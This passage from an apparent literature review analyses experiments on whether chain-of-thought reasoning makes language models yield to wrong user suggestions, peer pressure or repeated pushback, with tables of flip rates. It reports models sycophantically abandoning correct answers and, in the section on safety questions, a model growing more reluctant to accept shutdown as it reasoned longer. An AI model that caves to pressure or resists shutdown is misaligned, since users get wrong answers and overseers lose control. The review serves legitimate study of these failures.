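Qu and colleagues suggest that the models relied on their own earlier reasoning. The models used chain-of-thought for both answers, so the conversation already contained a model's argument for its first choice when the peers' replies arrived. Deutsch and Gerard's students were much less likely to follow a group after they had written down their own judgement. Writing out an argument may have a similar effect on models, making them less likely to change their answers, whether right or wrong.

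In a separate condition, the models answered directly without writing an argument, saw the peers' responses, answered again, and then had to reflect on the whole conversation before giving a final answer. Reflection here too reduced both harmful changes, from 63.9% to 41.2%, and helpful ones, from 52.7% to 33.4%. Across all the peer conditions, it undid 47.9% of the harmful changes and 29.8% of the helpful ones, so it was somewhat selective but still undid many good corrections. The monitoring hypothesis predicts that reopening a question does harm, but in this case reflection restored right answers more often than it removed them.

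### Chain-of-thought against a suggested answer

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested six models on about 3,000 questions with a correct answer, covering mathematics, general knowledge and common misconceptions. As in the medical experiment, the question itself contained a wrong suggestion. Either the user made the suggestion and asked what the model thought, or "a Stanford professor" suggested that it was possibly true. The models either gave only an answer or thought step by step first.

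Chain-of-thought made the three smaller models much less likely to adopt the suggestion. The first two number columns below cover questions the model originally answered correctly. The last two give the share of all questions on which the model switched to an answer that was neither its original nor the suggested one.

| Model and source of suggestion | Adopted it, direct | Adopted it, reasoning | Other change, direct | Other change, reasoning |
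|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, user | 50.5% | 25.1% | 4.2% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, professor | 50.7% | 18.4% | 4.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, user | 38.3% | 8.2% | 6.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, professor | 83.9% | 20.7% | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, user | 21.9% | 14.5% | 5.7% | 25.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, professor | 50.4% | 23.3% | 5.6% | 24.3% |

Feng and colleagues treat the other changes as independent reasoning because the model did not adopt anyone's suggestion. But if the original answer was right, any other answer is wrong, and a flip rate would count the change. We can make a rough estimate by assuming that these changes were as common among originally right answers as among the rest. Llama-3.1-8B would then have lost about 56% of its right answers with reasoning and 55% without when the user made the suggestion. Gemma-2-9B would have lost 40% with reasoning and 28% without, so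 *D* would be positive. Only Qwen2.5-7B would still clearly benefit from reasoning under both kinds of suggestion, losing 25% with reasoning and 45% without when the suggestion came from the user, and 35% with and 85% without when it came from the professor.

This estimate probably exaggerates the losses from reasoning. Models change initially wrong answers more readily than right ones, and some of the other changes must have been corrections. The reference answer also came from a run without reasoning, so a model could change its answer because it had worked the problem out rather than because of the suggestion. Even so, the drop in sycophancy is not evidence that the flip rate fell as much.

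Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the opposite effect. With chain-of-thought, it switched from a right answer to the user's suggestion 17.2% of the time, up from 8.1%, and to the professor's 25.1% of the time, up from 16.0%. Its rate of other changes stayed at 3% to 4%, so this result is less open to doubt. The finding is the reverse of the claim under test, since reasoning did more harm in a leading commercial model than in the small ones.

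Feng and colleagues also used about 3,000 questions without a correct answer, such as moral dilemmas and survey items on social attitudes. They counted how often a model followed the suggestion only when it reasoned, and how often it did so only when it did not reason. When the question included the user's opinion, reasoning prevented more cases of following than it caused in Qwen2.5-7B (624 against 86) and, narrowly, in Llama-3.1-8B (315 against 278). It caused more than it prevented in Gemma-2-9B (194 against 71), GPT-3.5 (598 against 225) and Claude (615 against 7). A model has little to check in a moral dilemma and can easily write a plausible argument for either side. Both the verification and the rationalisation hypotheses therefore predict that reasoning should protect less on such questions than on factual ones, as it did here.

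Feng and colleagues mostly used suggestions in their experiment, but they report that chain-of-thought also reduced sycophancy when the user challenged an answer the model had already given.

### Why the same model gives opposite results

Llama-3.1-8B yielded more with reasoning in Kim and Flanigan's experiment and less in Feng and colleagues'. The subject matter explains part of the difference, since Kim and Flanigan's per-model figures are for moral questions on which the models scored at chance. It can't explain all of it, because harmful compliance also rose on average for factual questions.

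The number of options may matter more. Reasoning seems to make Llama-3.1-8B's answers less stable in general. When a question has four or five options, most unstable answers are not the suggested one, so Feng and colleagues do not count them as sycophancy. With only two options, any change away from the right answer is a change to the suggested one. The same instability would then look like resistance in the experiment with more options and compliance in the one with two.

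The wording differed as well. A model has more room to disagree with a professor who thinks an answer is possibly true than with award-winning experts who call it the only correct one. A model limited to two sentences also has little chance to work through a problem. If it only mentions the experts, its reasoning adds to the pressure without checking anything. GPT-4o's compliance rose with free reasoning, which is evidence against the two-sentence limit as an explanation, but that test used moral questions.

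### Hard puzzles and maximum reasoning

Reasoning showed its clearest benefit in two large models. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models with reasoning switched off, then ran two of them, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, at their maximum reasoning setting. In each test, the model answered a question, and the user then insisted on a wrong answer in three further messages. The study counted an adoption when the model endorsed the user's answer in its last reply but not in its first.

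The experiment varied how hard it was to check the user's claim. In one logic puzzle, the clues determine the nationality, house colour and pet of each of three residents. One clue is that the Swede's house is white, which is enough to refute a user who insists it is red. If the user insists that the Dane owns the dog, the model has to combine four clues to find a contradiction. Yang and colleagues used a solver to find the smallest number of clues needed to refute each wrong answer, and asked an easy and a hard question about every puzzle.

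With reasoning off, the eight models adopted the user's answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue refuted it and in 48.0% when it took 12 or 16 clues to refute it. For facts such as the boiling point of water, the rate was 1.3%. Every model yielded more often on a puzzle's hard question than on its easy one. This strongly supports the idea behind the verification hypothesis, that models resist claims they can check.

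When a model yields on a hard puzzle, Yang and colleagues call it a *flip* if the model could have solved the puzzle and *deference* if it could not. Every item appeared in 13 versions that differed only in how the user applied pressure, and the model always gave a first answer before the pressure began. To classify a conversation, they looked at the first answers in the other 12. They counted the model as able to solve the item if at least 80% of those answers were right and unable if at most 20% were, and they left out items in between. Using only the other conversations keeps a lucky or unlucky first answer from determining its own classification.

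On hard puzzles, the models flipped in 11 of 310 conversations (3.5%) and deferred in 114 of 321 (35.5%). Claude Sonnet 5 flipped in 1 of 80 conversations and deferred in 13 of 24. Most of the yielding came from models that had no reliable answer before the pushback.

The ordinary flip rate does not make this distinction. It counts changes from any correct first answer, including a lucky guess, and excludes deference after a wrong one. Small models can solve fewer problems, so lucky guesses may make up more of their correct answers. A high flip rate in a small model may therefore be mostly deference. Guo and colleagues found that models mainly abandon answers they give inconsistently, which fits this interpretation.

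Maximum reasoning removed yielding on the puzzles completely. The two models' results on the hard questions were as follows.

| | Solved at first, off | Solved at first, maximum | Adopted user's answer, off | Adopted user's answer, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69.9% | 100% | 19.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.4% | 98.1% | 12.5% | 0% |

Neither model gave way in any conversation about puzzles or systems of equations (548 for Claude and 648 for GPT-5.6 Luna). Claude's 19-point improvement is somewhat inflated because Claude ran out of tokens on 14 items, mostly the largest problems, so those conversations have no result at the maximum setting. In conversations with results at both settings, Claude's adoption rate fell by 7.8 points (95% interval 0.8 to 16.7). GPT-5.6 Luna's fell by 12.5 points.

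The effect on the flip rate must have been much smaller. Even with reasoning off, Claude rarely gave up answers it could reliably reach, so the rate had almost no room to improve. Reasoning helped mainly by letting the models solve the puzzles, and they then kept their answers under pushback. The user benefits equally whether reasoning helps a model solve more puzzles or give up fewer correct answers, but a smaller model might not provide either benefit. If it reasons for thousands of tokens and still can't solve the puzzle, it has no better basis for answering the objection than it had before.

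The 4B Qwen3 models complicate this account. The Thinking version was three points more accurate than the Instruct version on the medical questions, but it adopted the user's answer more often on questions it had initially answered correctly. Medical questions rely more on recalled knowledge than logic puzzles do, so they are harder to check by reasoning.

Maximum reasoning had less consistent effects when there was no answer to verify. Yang and colleagues also had users ask for a choice between two reasonable options, such as a warm bath or a slow walk, and then press for one. With maximum reasoning, Claude's endorsement of the user's choice fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed at about 90%. Agreeing with the user was not a mistake here, so these figures are weak evidence about robustness, but they suggest that reasoning can make one model more independent and leave another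 unchanged.

### Differences other than reasoning

In the two comparisons of small sibling models, reasoning is not the only difference. A Thinking or Think model was trained with different examples and rewards than its Instruct sibling, which could make it more or less deferential even without a reasoning trace. Running the Thinking model with an empty reasoning block would help separate the effect of training from that of reasoning, although the model may behave oddly without a step it has learned to rely on. Neither Christophe and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues report such a test.

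The prompted experiments hold training constant but have a less reliable "off" condition. One of the six models in Feng and colleagues' study, OpenAI's o3-mini, reasons privately before it replies even when the prompt asks only for an answer, so its two conditions compare some reasoning with more. Kim and Flanigan included two Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode, and do not state whether they switched it off. With reasoning off in Yang and colleagues' experiment, models often quoted the clue that contradicted the user or substituted the user's numbers into an equation in their visible reply. These simple checks let them resist on the easy items.

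If a model reasons in both conditions, the measured difference will usually understate the effect of reasoning, which can hide either harm or protection. In Lee's experiment with Qwen3-4B, longer visible replies raised the flip rate by five points even though thinking mode was off throughout. By comparison, the 4B Thinking and Instruct models differed by only six or seven points on the medical questions.

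Most of the experiments also turn reasoning on for both the first answer and the response to pressure. The first answer may then be better, the conversation may contain an argument for it, and the model can think about the objection. Any of these could change the flip rate. To isolate the effect of thinking about the objection, an experimenter would have to give a model the same first answer, written without reasoning, and let it reason only after the pushback. Qu and colleagues' reflection condition comes closest, but the models reflected after they had already answered the peers once, so many of them were deciding whether to take back a concession.

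## Comparisons between models of different size and type

Few experiments switch reasoning on and off in small models under pushback. Many more compare different models, either small models with large ones or reasoning models with ordinary ones. These comparisons can show whether small models are less robust to begin with, which would make them more vulnerable to any harm from reasoning, but they are much less able to show that reasoning causes the harm.

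### How often small models give in

The September 2026 study by Aamir and Bin Adil gives a baseline for very small models. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B answered trivia questions, and a scripted user then challenged each answer in four separate conversations, by expressing plain doubt, claiming to be an expert, saying that everyone else disagreed, or complaining that the answer was upsetting. Across the four objections, Qwen replaced 41.8% of its right answers with wrong ones and Llama replaced 43.1%. They corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers, respectively.

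The correction rates come from just 34 questions per model, so they are rough, but the imbalance is large. Llama got 56% of the original question pool right. If a user objected to every answer, right or wrong, and the rates held, about 33% would be right afterwards, counting withdrawn answers as lost.

The two models were most vulnerable to different objections. Plain doubt overturned 49.7% of Qwen's right answers, and the upset user overturned 37.7%. For Llama, the figures were 37.8% and 52.4%. Both differences were statistically significant, so which model seems firmer depends on which of these objections an experimenter uses.

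None of the four objections contains an alternative answer, so small models can lose about four in ten of their right answers without being offered a wrong one to argue for. The experiment did not vary reasoning, so it does not show whether reasoning would increase or reduce these losses.

### Peer pressure in KAIROS

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala et al., 2025) tested five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on a benchmark called KAIROS. Each model first answers a question alone. It then sees the question again as a contestant in a quiz with three to six simulated peers. The prompt includes four earlier rounds, and the number in which the peers agreed with the model ranges from none to all four, to vary how trustworthy they seem.

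In the current round, each peer either supports the model's first answer or opposes it. If the model was right, an opponent picks the wrong option that was either most or least plausible to the model. If the model was wrong, some opponents give the right answer. When peers backed the most plausible wrong option, Qwen2.5-14B kept 67.5% of its right answers if they had never agreed with it in earlier rounds, and 54.0% if they always had.

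Larger models gave up a smaller share of their right answers. Averaged over all peer types, this flip rate was 33% for Qwen2.5-3B and 26% for Qwen2.5-14B, and in the Llama family it fell from 36% at 3 billion parameters to 32% at 8 billion. Yet the larger Qwen model's overall accuracy fell from about 64% alone to 58% with peers, while the smaller model's rose from about 48% to 49%. The larger model had more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones for the peers to correct, so its accuracy could fall further even though it flipped less often.

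Song and colleagues also tried two prompts meant to make models more independent. The "empowered" prompt encourages the model to be confident and judge its peers' answers critically. The "reflective" prompt asks it to reconsider its answer after responding to its peers. The table shows accuracy on 333 hard maths problems.

| Model | Standard, alone | Standard, peers | Empowered, alone | Empowered, peers | Reflective, peers |
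|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 36.6% | 63.4% | 34.2% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 39.0% | 67.0% | 44.4% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.2% | 43.8% | 75.1% | 73.0% | 49.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.5% | 26.7% | 21.6% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1% | 29.4% | 54.4% | 28.8% | 22.5% |

The standard prompt calls for only an answer. The empowered prompt nearly doubled Qwen2.5-3B's score without peers, probably because the model worked through the problems, but the gain disappeared when peers were present. Qwen2.5-14B made a similar gain and kept almost all of it with peers present.

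Lack of ability can't fully explain why the prompt helped the larger model more, because the 3B model could solve nearly two-thirds of these problems on its own. The interference hypothesis suggests that a small model may be less able to keep a multi-step calculation separate from the other text and rival answers that peers and earlier rounds add to the prompt. A simpler possibility is that small models copied the short, fixed format of their answers in earlier rounds and stopped working the problems out. The length of their replies would help distinguish these explanations.

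The pattern was less consistent on questions about code. With the empowered prompt, the gap between accuracy alone and accuracy with peers was 12 points for both the 3B and 14B Qwen models, and 26 points for the 7B model. Still, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, a later version of the study, also concludes that larger models resist social pressure better than smaller ones and benefit from such prompts.

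The reflective prompt more directly tests what happens when a model thinks again after social pressure. On the maths problems, it raised accuracy by 16 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 6 for Qwen2.5-14B, and lowered it by 5 to 7 points for the other three models. Differences of 5 points on 333 problems could easily be due to chance. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with reflection while the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-7B did much better, so size is only part of the explanation.

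### Code generation with nobody objecting

Reasoning can lower a small model's accuracy even without social pressure. *Think Less, Code Better* (Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues, 2026) compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. The models wrote Python programs, with or without a comment at the top of the prompt telling them to think step by step.

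On a set of 164 problems, the comment raised the score of the 1.5B base version of Qwen2.5-Coder from 9.8% to 23.2% and lowered that of the instruction-tuned version from 64.6% to 49.4%. Among the instruction-tuned models, only the smallest was harmed. The changes at 7 billion and 14 billion parameters were −0.6 and +2.4 points, and neither was significant. On two other sets of problems, the 1.5B model lost only 3.6 and 2.6 points, and the 2.6-point loss was not significant.

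Part of the harm came from a 512-token limit on each reply. With the comment, the instruction-tuned model's average reply grew from 227 to 339 tokens, and the share of replies that hit the limit before finishing the program rose from 1.2% to 9.1%. None of the unfinished programs worked. Ghoshal and colleagues estimate that truncation accounts for about a third of the lost accuracy. The rest came from programs that fit within the limit, which were wrong more often with the comment than without it.

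The base model's improvement is weak evidence that reasoning helps, because its replies shrank from 317 tokens to 253. It may have processed the comment as ordinary documentation and reached the code sooner. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B barely changed. Its instruction-tuned version wrote two more tokens on average and scored about the same, so the instruction to think seems to have produced no extra reasoning.

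The exact wording also mattered. On half of the problems, the instruction-tuned Qwen model scored 47.6% with no comment, 34.1% when told to think step by step, and 48.8% when told to plan its solution before coding. Because planning did not lower the score, the step-by-step drop may come less from a small model's limited capacity to reason before writing a program than from how instruction training taught it to respond to a particular phrase.

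A small model that reasons under pushback may therefore make some errors unrelated to the user, and the control runs for *D* would detect them.

### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

Three studies compare how models trained to reason and ordinary models respond to pressure. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) used SYCON-Bench to measure how long 17 models held a position over five turns. In the debate test, the model defends an assigned side while the user repeatedly disagrees without giving a reason. In the other two tests, the user defends a stereotype or a false assumption with support such as anecdotes and claims that others agree. The table gives the average number of turns each model held its position.

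| Model | Debate | Stereotypes | False assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.90 | 1.32 | 2.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | 4.16 | 1.99 | 2.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 4.85 | 2.72 | 3.21 |
| GPT-4o (ordinary) | 4.67 | 1.23 | 2.92 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 4.97 | 2.31 | 2.98 |

The reasoning model was firmer in every comparison between models from the same company, and the larger Qwen model was much firmer than the smaller one. But the debate test has no right answer. On the false-assumptions test, which is the closest to a test of capitulation, o3-mini held out only 0.06 turns longer than GPT-4o.

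Hong and colleagues also checked whether models accepted false assumptions out of ignorance. When a model had failed to point out a false assumption, they asked it directly whether the claim was true. Depending on the model, it correctly said no in 51% to 75% of these cases, and Hong and colleagues conclude that most of the failures were sycophancy. However, the low end of that range is no better than guessing, since the right answer was always no and a model choosing randomly between yes and no would be right about half the time.

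Li and colleagues reported in February 2026 that eight of nine reasoning models were significantly more consistent than GPT-4o when users challenged correct answers over eight rounds. Their consistency score counts each round less than half as much as the one before. On unweighted average accuracy across the eight rounds, two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (89.9%) and Claude 4.5 (86.3%), scored below GPT-4o (91.3%), though only Claude's shortfall was significant.

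The reasoning models also differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave up 5% of its right answers at some point in the eight rounds, while Claude 4.5 gave up 52%. Differences in knowledge complicate such comparisons. Claude started with 664 right answers and GPT-4o with only 547, and the extra ones probably included harder questions, on which a model is less confident.

Li and colleagues attribute half of all failures to "self-doubt" and "social conformity". These labels mostly follow the wording of the challenge rather than independent evidence of why the model gave way. Self-doubt covers two of the eight challenges and social conformity three, so together they should account for most failures even if every challenge worked equally well. Dividing the failures by the number of challenges gives a fairer comparison:

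| Type of challenge | Failures | Number of challenges | Failures per challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain doubt or disagreement | 338 | 2 | 169 |
| Naming a wrong answer | 155 | 1 | 155 |
| Emotional appeal or rudeness | 278 | 2 | 139 |
| Expert, majority or false agreement | 337 | 3 | 112 |

Another 239 failures, labelled "fatigue", are not tied to any challenge. By this measure, plain doubt did slightly more damage than a named wrong answer. Individual models had opposite weaknesses that are not visible in the averages, as in the two very small models. GPT-5.1 failed 18 times under the two plain challenges and 3 times when the user named an answer, whereas Grok-4.1 failed 8 times under the plain challenges and 44 times when the user named an answer.

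The third study, Jittham's *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), found almost no difference between reasoning and ordinary models, at least on its main measure. It asked three pairs of models whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then had the user insist on the opposite of the model's answer. The share of reviews that models called genuine rose by 11.3 percentage points for the reasoning models and 11.0 for the ordinary ones.

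The change in the share of reviews a model calls genuine is a poor measure of how firmly it holds its answers. A model that gave way equally often in both directions would call the same share genuine as before, and so would appear firm. GPT-4.1, one of the ordinary models, already called 92.5% of reviews genuine, so its share had little room to rise. For the other two ordinary models, the share rose by an average of 14.5 points.

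Reasoning models changed a right answer to a wrong one in 17.3% of all trials and ordinary models did so in 21.5%, a difference Jittham found not to be significant. Dividing each model's share by its initial accuracy gives the proportion of its right answers that it lost. The reasoning model was clearly firmer in two of the three pairs: Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 24% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 41%, while DeepSeek's R1 lost 31% and V3 53%. OpenAI's models were nearly tied, with o3 losing 24% and GPT-4.1 losing 23%.

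Even these flip rates may be unreliable. The task has only two possible answers and V3 started at 51.5% accuracy, so many of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode is optional, and Jittham mentions reasoning tokens only for o3 and R1, so Claude may have answered without reasoning. The reported changes of answer also imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points on average, but the accuracy table shows a fall of 6.3 points.

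### What varies along with reasoning

The models in these pairs differ in more than reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is newer and more capable than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Li and colleagues' nine models come from six companies, and their only non-reasoning model is older than most of the others. A newer or larger model usually knows more, so it favors right answers over the alternatives more strongly and would be harder to sway even if neither model reasoned.

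Training can change a model's firmness even when its size stays the same. Hong and colleagues tested whether base and instruction-tuned models kept their position in a debate after the user disagreed once. Tuning lowered the rate from 71% to 15% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 94% to 45% in Llama-3.1-8B. In the larger models, it lowered the rate only from 100% to 98% in Qwen2.5-14B and raised it from 89% to 100% in Qwen2.5-72B. Base models tend to repeat themselves, which makes them look firmer than they are. Even so, much of the apparent weakness of small models may come from how instruction tuning affects them rather than from size itself.

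In KAIROS, Song and colleagues trained their models to imitate short correct answers, and the share of right answers the models kept under peer pressure fell by about 16 points. That drop is more than twice the 7-point difference between Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-14B.

Researchers also trained models on quizzes that included peers, letting the models reason freely and rewarding right final answers. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from about 48% to 62% alone and from about 49% to 58% with peers. Unlike the original model, the trained one did worse with peers than alone. Because it learned to reason and to take quizzes among peers at the same time, neither its higher accuracy nor its drop with peers can be attributed to reasoning alone.

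DeepSeek's R1 and V3 are the fairest comparison among the large models, because DeepSeek built both on the same base model. R1 was firmer than V3 in SYCON-Bench and on the hotel reviews. This gives only weak support to the verification hypothesis, because a model has little to check in a debate or a hotel review. In SYCON-Bench, both reasoning models also had a larger advantage on stereotypes than on false assumptions, where checking facts should help most. Training that rewards right answers instead of pleasing ones could explain R1's firmness at least as well as verification does.

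These comparisons favour the interference hypothesis most, because small models lost their gains on multi-step maths when the prompt filled with peers' answers and a larger model did not. The coding results fit it only partly, since planning did no harm. The coding results also count against monitoring as a general explanation, because monitoring predicts little harm on problems that have to be worked out, such as writing a program. Monitoring fits better with Qwen2.5-1.5B's losses under plain doubt, but only an experiment that varied reasoning could show whether thinking again caused them. Rationalisation may matter in some models, such as Grok-4.1, but a named wrong answer was not especially harmful across the nine models.

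None of the three studies of reasoning models includes a model known to be small, so the Qwen3 and Olmo pairs are still the closest evidence on small models. In each pair, the reasoning version yielded more to pressure on at least one measure.

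## Experiments that vary the length of reasoning

Turning reasoning on or off compares only two conditions, while varying its length can also show whether some reasoning helps and more of it harms. Most experiments that vary length measure how longer reasoning affects an answer without pushback, which is the control that *D* needs.

### How Gema and colleagues controlled length

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse as they reason longer. They report results for nine reasoning models: three from Anthropic's Claude family, three from OpenAI (o3-mini, o4-mini and o3), DeepSeek's R1, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. The smallest models of known size have 32 billion parameters.

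In one setup, the researchers told the model how long to think. They gave the Claude and open models budgets of up to 16,384 tokens, added a phrase such as "think harder", and told them to use every token. OpenAI's models instead have built-in low, medium and high settings. Larger budgets produced longer traces, but not proportionally longer.

In a second setup, the researchers let the length of the model's replies vary naturally. They drew five replies to each question, ranked them by length, and compared accuracy across the ranks. Each question contributes one reply to every rank, so hard questions cannot make long replies look worse. But a model may write more after making a mistake as it tries to correct it, so a long reply can be the result of a mistake rather than its cause.

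Assigned budgets are therefore better evidence that length itself does harm. But telling a model to use every token could suggest that the question is hard. To check this, the researchers told models that they didn't have to use the whole budget. The Claude models still got worse with longer reasoning on the counting task with number distractors, described next.

### Counting, predicting grades and solving puzzles

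The simplest task is to count two things, so the answer is always two. A prompt might list a board game and a video game, include as many as five distracting sentences about probabilities, and end with the question of how many games there are. Another version uses snippets of Python code as distractors.

The table shows some of the largest effects, along with results from a question about being shut down.

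| Task and model | How length varied | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, number distractors, Claude Opus 4 | Assigned | nearly 100% | 85–90% |
| Counting, five number distractors, R1 | Model's choice | 70% | 30% |
| Counting, code distractors, Claude Opus 4 | Assigned | nearly 100% | about 80% |
| Accepting shutdown, Claude Sonnet 4 | Assigned | 60% | 47% |
| Accepting shutdown, o3 | Assigned | 72% | 76% |

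With thinking off, Claude Opus 4 answered the board-game question correctly and explained its answer in a few short paragraphs. With the largest thinking budget, it repeatedly reached the right answer in its trace but kept returning to a 13% probability in one of the distractors. It finally answered, incorrectly, 26, or 13 × 2.

Other models did not follow this pattern. In tests with assigned reasoning budgets and number distractors, o3-mini and o3 stayed nearly perfect, and Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B improved when they went from no reasoning to a short trace.

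The Claude result fits the interference hypothesis, because the distracting numbers compete with the right one. It also fits the monitoring hypothesis, because the model reconsidered an answer it already had. A variant of the task counts against the idea that the amount of competing text is what matters. Gema and colleagues worded trivial questions to resemble famous paradoxes, such as the birthday problem, and models tried to apply the complicated solutions they had learned. Adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3, probably because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

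In another task, models predicted students' grades on a ten-point scale from facts about their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. For one student whose real grade was 7.3, it predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a short reasoning budget and 5 with the longest. The students in Wilson and Schooler's jam study made a similar mistake when analysing their reasons led them to rely on poor criteria.

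The effect again varied by model, and Qwen3-32B's predictions improved with a larger budget. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their real grades, almost none of the models predicted worse with longer reasoning. This fits the verification hypothesis, since the models could check their guesses against the examples.

The hardest task was a set of 200 logic puzzles, in which clues determine the hobbies, sports and other traits of five to eight people. When the models chose their own reasoning length, all nine were less accurate in their longer replies. The longest traces often contained repeated tests of different arrangements and doubts about correct deductions. But when the researchers assigned a reasoning budget, the Claude models and o3-mini generally did better with more reasoning, and most of the others had no clear trend. The paper's broad conclusion that longer reasoning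 harms deduction therefore depends mainly on the results without assigned budgets, where mistakes could have lengthened the traces.

### The safety questions

Gema and colleagues also used 15 sets of AI safety questions on topics such as power-seeking, cooperation with other AIs and willingness to accept changes. Most trends were flat or noisy. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the clearest inverse scaling, becoming more reluctant to be shut down as it reasoned longer. R1's acceptance rate on the same questions stayed at about 71% to 72%.

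None of the 15 sets measures sycophancy. The closest test, in an appendix, adds distractors about AI alignment to the counting task. One is a statement that 90% of models agree with the user's preference for a total of 4. This attributes a wrong answer to the user, yet accuracy stayed nearly perfect at every reasoning length.

This is weak evidence that longer reasoning does not increase sycophancy. The sentence describes what other models do, and the user never claims that the answer is 4. The models could also easily count the two objects, so the test provides little evidence about questions on which they are unsure.

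### Tasks that get worse with model size

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Gema and colleagues gave nine of these tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, and found that longer reasoning mostly left accuracy unchanged or improved it. One exception was a task that involved finishing a familiar phrase in an unfamiliar way. Claude's accuracy on this task fell when it began to reason, but did not fall further as the reasoning got longer.

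Gema and colleagues conclude that size and reasoning length expose different weaknesses. In several tasks, larger models fail because they have learned common patterns more strongly. For example, one task redefines π as 462, and a model that has learned the usual value well may use it anyway. Longer reasoning does not strengthen that habit, and it lets the model restate the new definition before answering. Some tasks had also become too easy to show much change. On one logic test, all three models scored above 98% at every reasoning length.

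The same models showed no inverse scaling on primary-school arithmetic, even when the problems included irrelevant sentences. But these problems hardly test long reasoning, because the models' traces were under 1,000 tokens.

### Error accumulation and the inverted U

Accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning and then falls. A longer chain divides a problem into easier steps, but every step is another chance to make a mistake. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *When More is Less* by training versions of GPT-2, an early language model, to add numbers. They controlled how many additions the model did in each step. On problems with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with five steps, 89% with twelve and 68% with 24.

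Their formula for the accuracy of an *N*-step chain is, apart from a constant,

[(1 − *s*)(1 − *T*/(*NM*))]ᴺ

where *T* is the number of operations in the problem and *M* is the number the model can handle in a single step. The term *s* is the chance of setting up the wrong sub-problem, and *T*/(*NM*) is the chance of solving it incorrectly. More steps make each sub-problem easier, but they also raise the expression to a higher power.

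Suppose that *s* is 2%, and that *T*/*M* is 0.9 for a weak model and 0.3 for one that is three times as capable.

| Steps | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 68.6% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 69.4% |
| 5 | 33.5% | 66.3% |
| 10 | 31.8% | 60.3% |
| 20 | 26.6% | 49.3% |

The weak model does best with about five steps and the strong one with about two. The formula treats every mistake as permanent, but in the two-state example a later check could restore a lost answer.

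### The best length for a small model

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models. They drew 60 solutions of varied length to each of 30 difficult competition problems and counted the steps. Accuracy peaked at 14 steps in the 1.5B model and at 4 in the 72B model. The sample of problems is small, but *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives the same relationship from a different theory. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) found that the best length increased with problem difficulty in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

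These results count against telling small models to think less. A small model can do less in each step, so cutting its 14 steps to 4 would make every step too hard. The results also give no reason to expect that excessive reasoning harms small models most. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, the gap in accuracy between the best length and the longest grew with model size, reaching up to 40 points at 72 billion parameters. In the invented example, going from the best length in the table to 20 steps lowers accuracy by 7 points for the weak model and 20 for the strong one.

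However, these are the best lengths for solving a problem from scratch. A model that receives pushback already has an answer in the conversation, and the best length for keeping a correct answer could be much shorter.

Attempts to shorten reasoning in small models have had mixed results. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested several training methods for doing this. The table shows how three of them changed the number of thinking tokens on easy questions, and accuracy on easy and hard ones.

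| Model and method | Tokens, easy | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, SB-DS | −91% | −9.3 points | −9.1 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AdaptThink | −82% | −0.7 points | +1.8 points |
| Qwen3-8B, L1 | −45% | −0.6 points | −13.1 points |

AdaptThink trains a model to decide when to think, which removed most of the tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. Telling Qwen3 models not to overthink reduced their tokens on easy questions by 23% without changing average accuracy, and lowered accuracy on hard questions by 1.1 points. So a mild instruction to be brief is fairly safe, but some larger cuts remove reasoning the model needs.

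### Easy questions in Qwen3

The monitoring hypothesis predicts that reasoning does the most harm when a model already knows the answer. Aggarwal and colleagues tested such questions, including "If a steel rod is 1 meter long, what is its length in centimeters?" They wrote 1,327 simple questions across 72 subjects, keeping only those that a separate model answered correctly all eight times, and added 133 easy maths problems.

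Every Qwen3 model in the table below was more accurate with thinking on, including the smallest. The models used about 1,500 to 1,600 thinking tokens per easy question, which was wasteful but did not reduce accuracy overall.

| Qwen3 model | Easy, off | Easy, thinking | Hard, off | Hard, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
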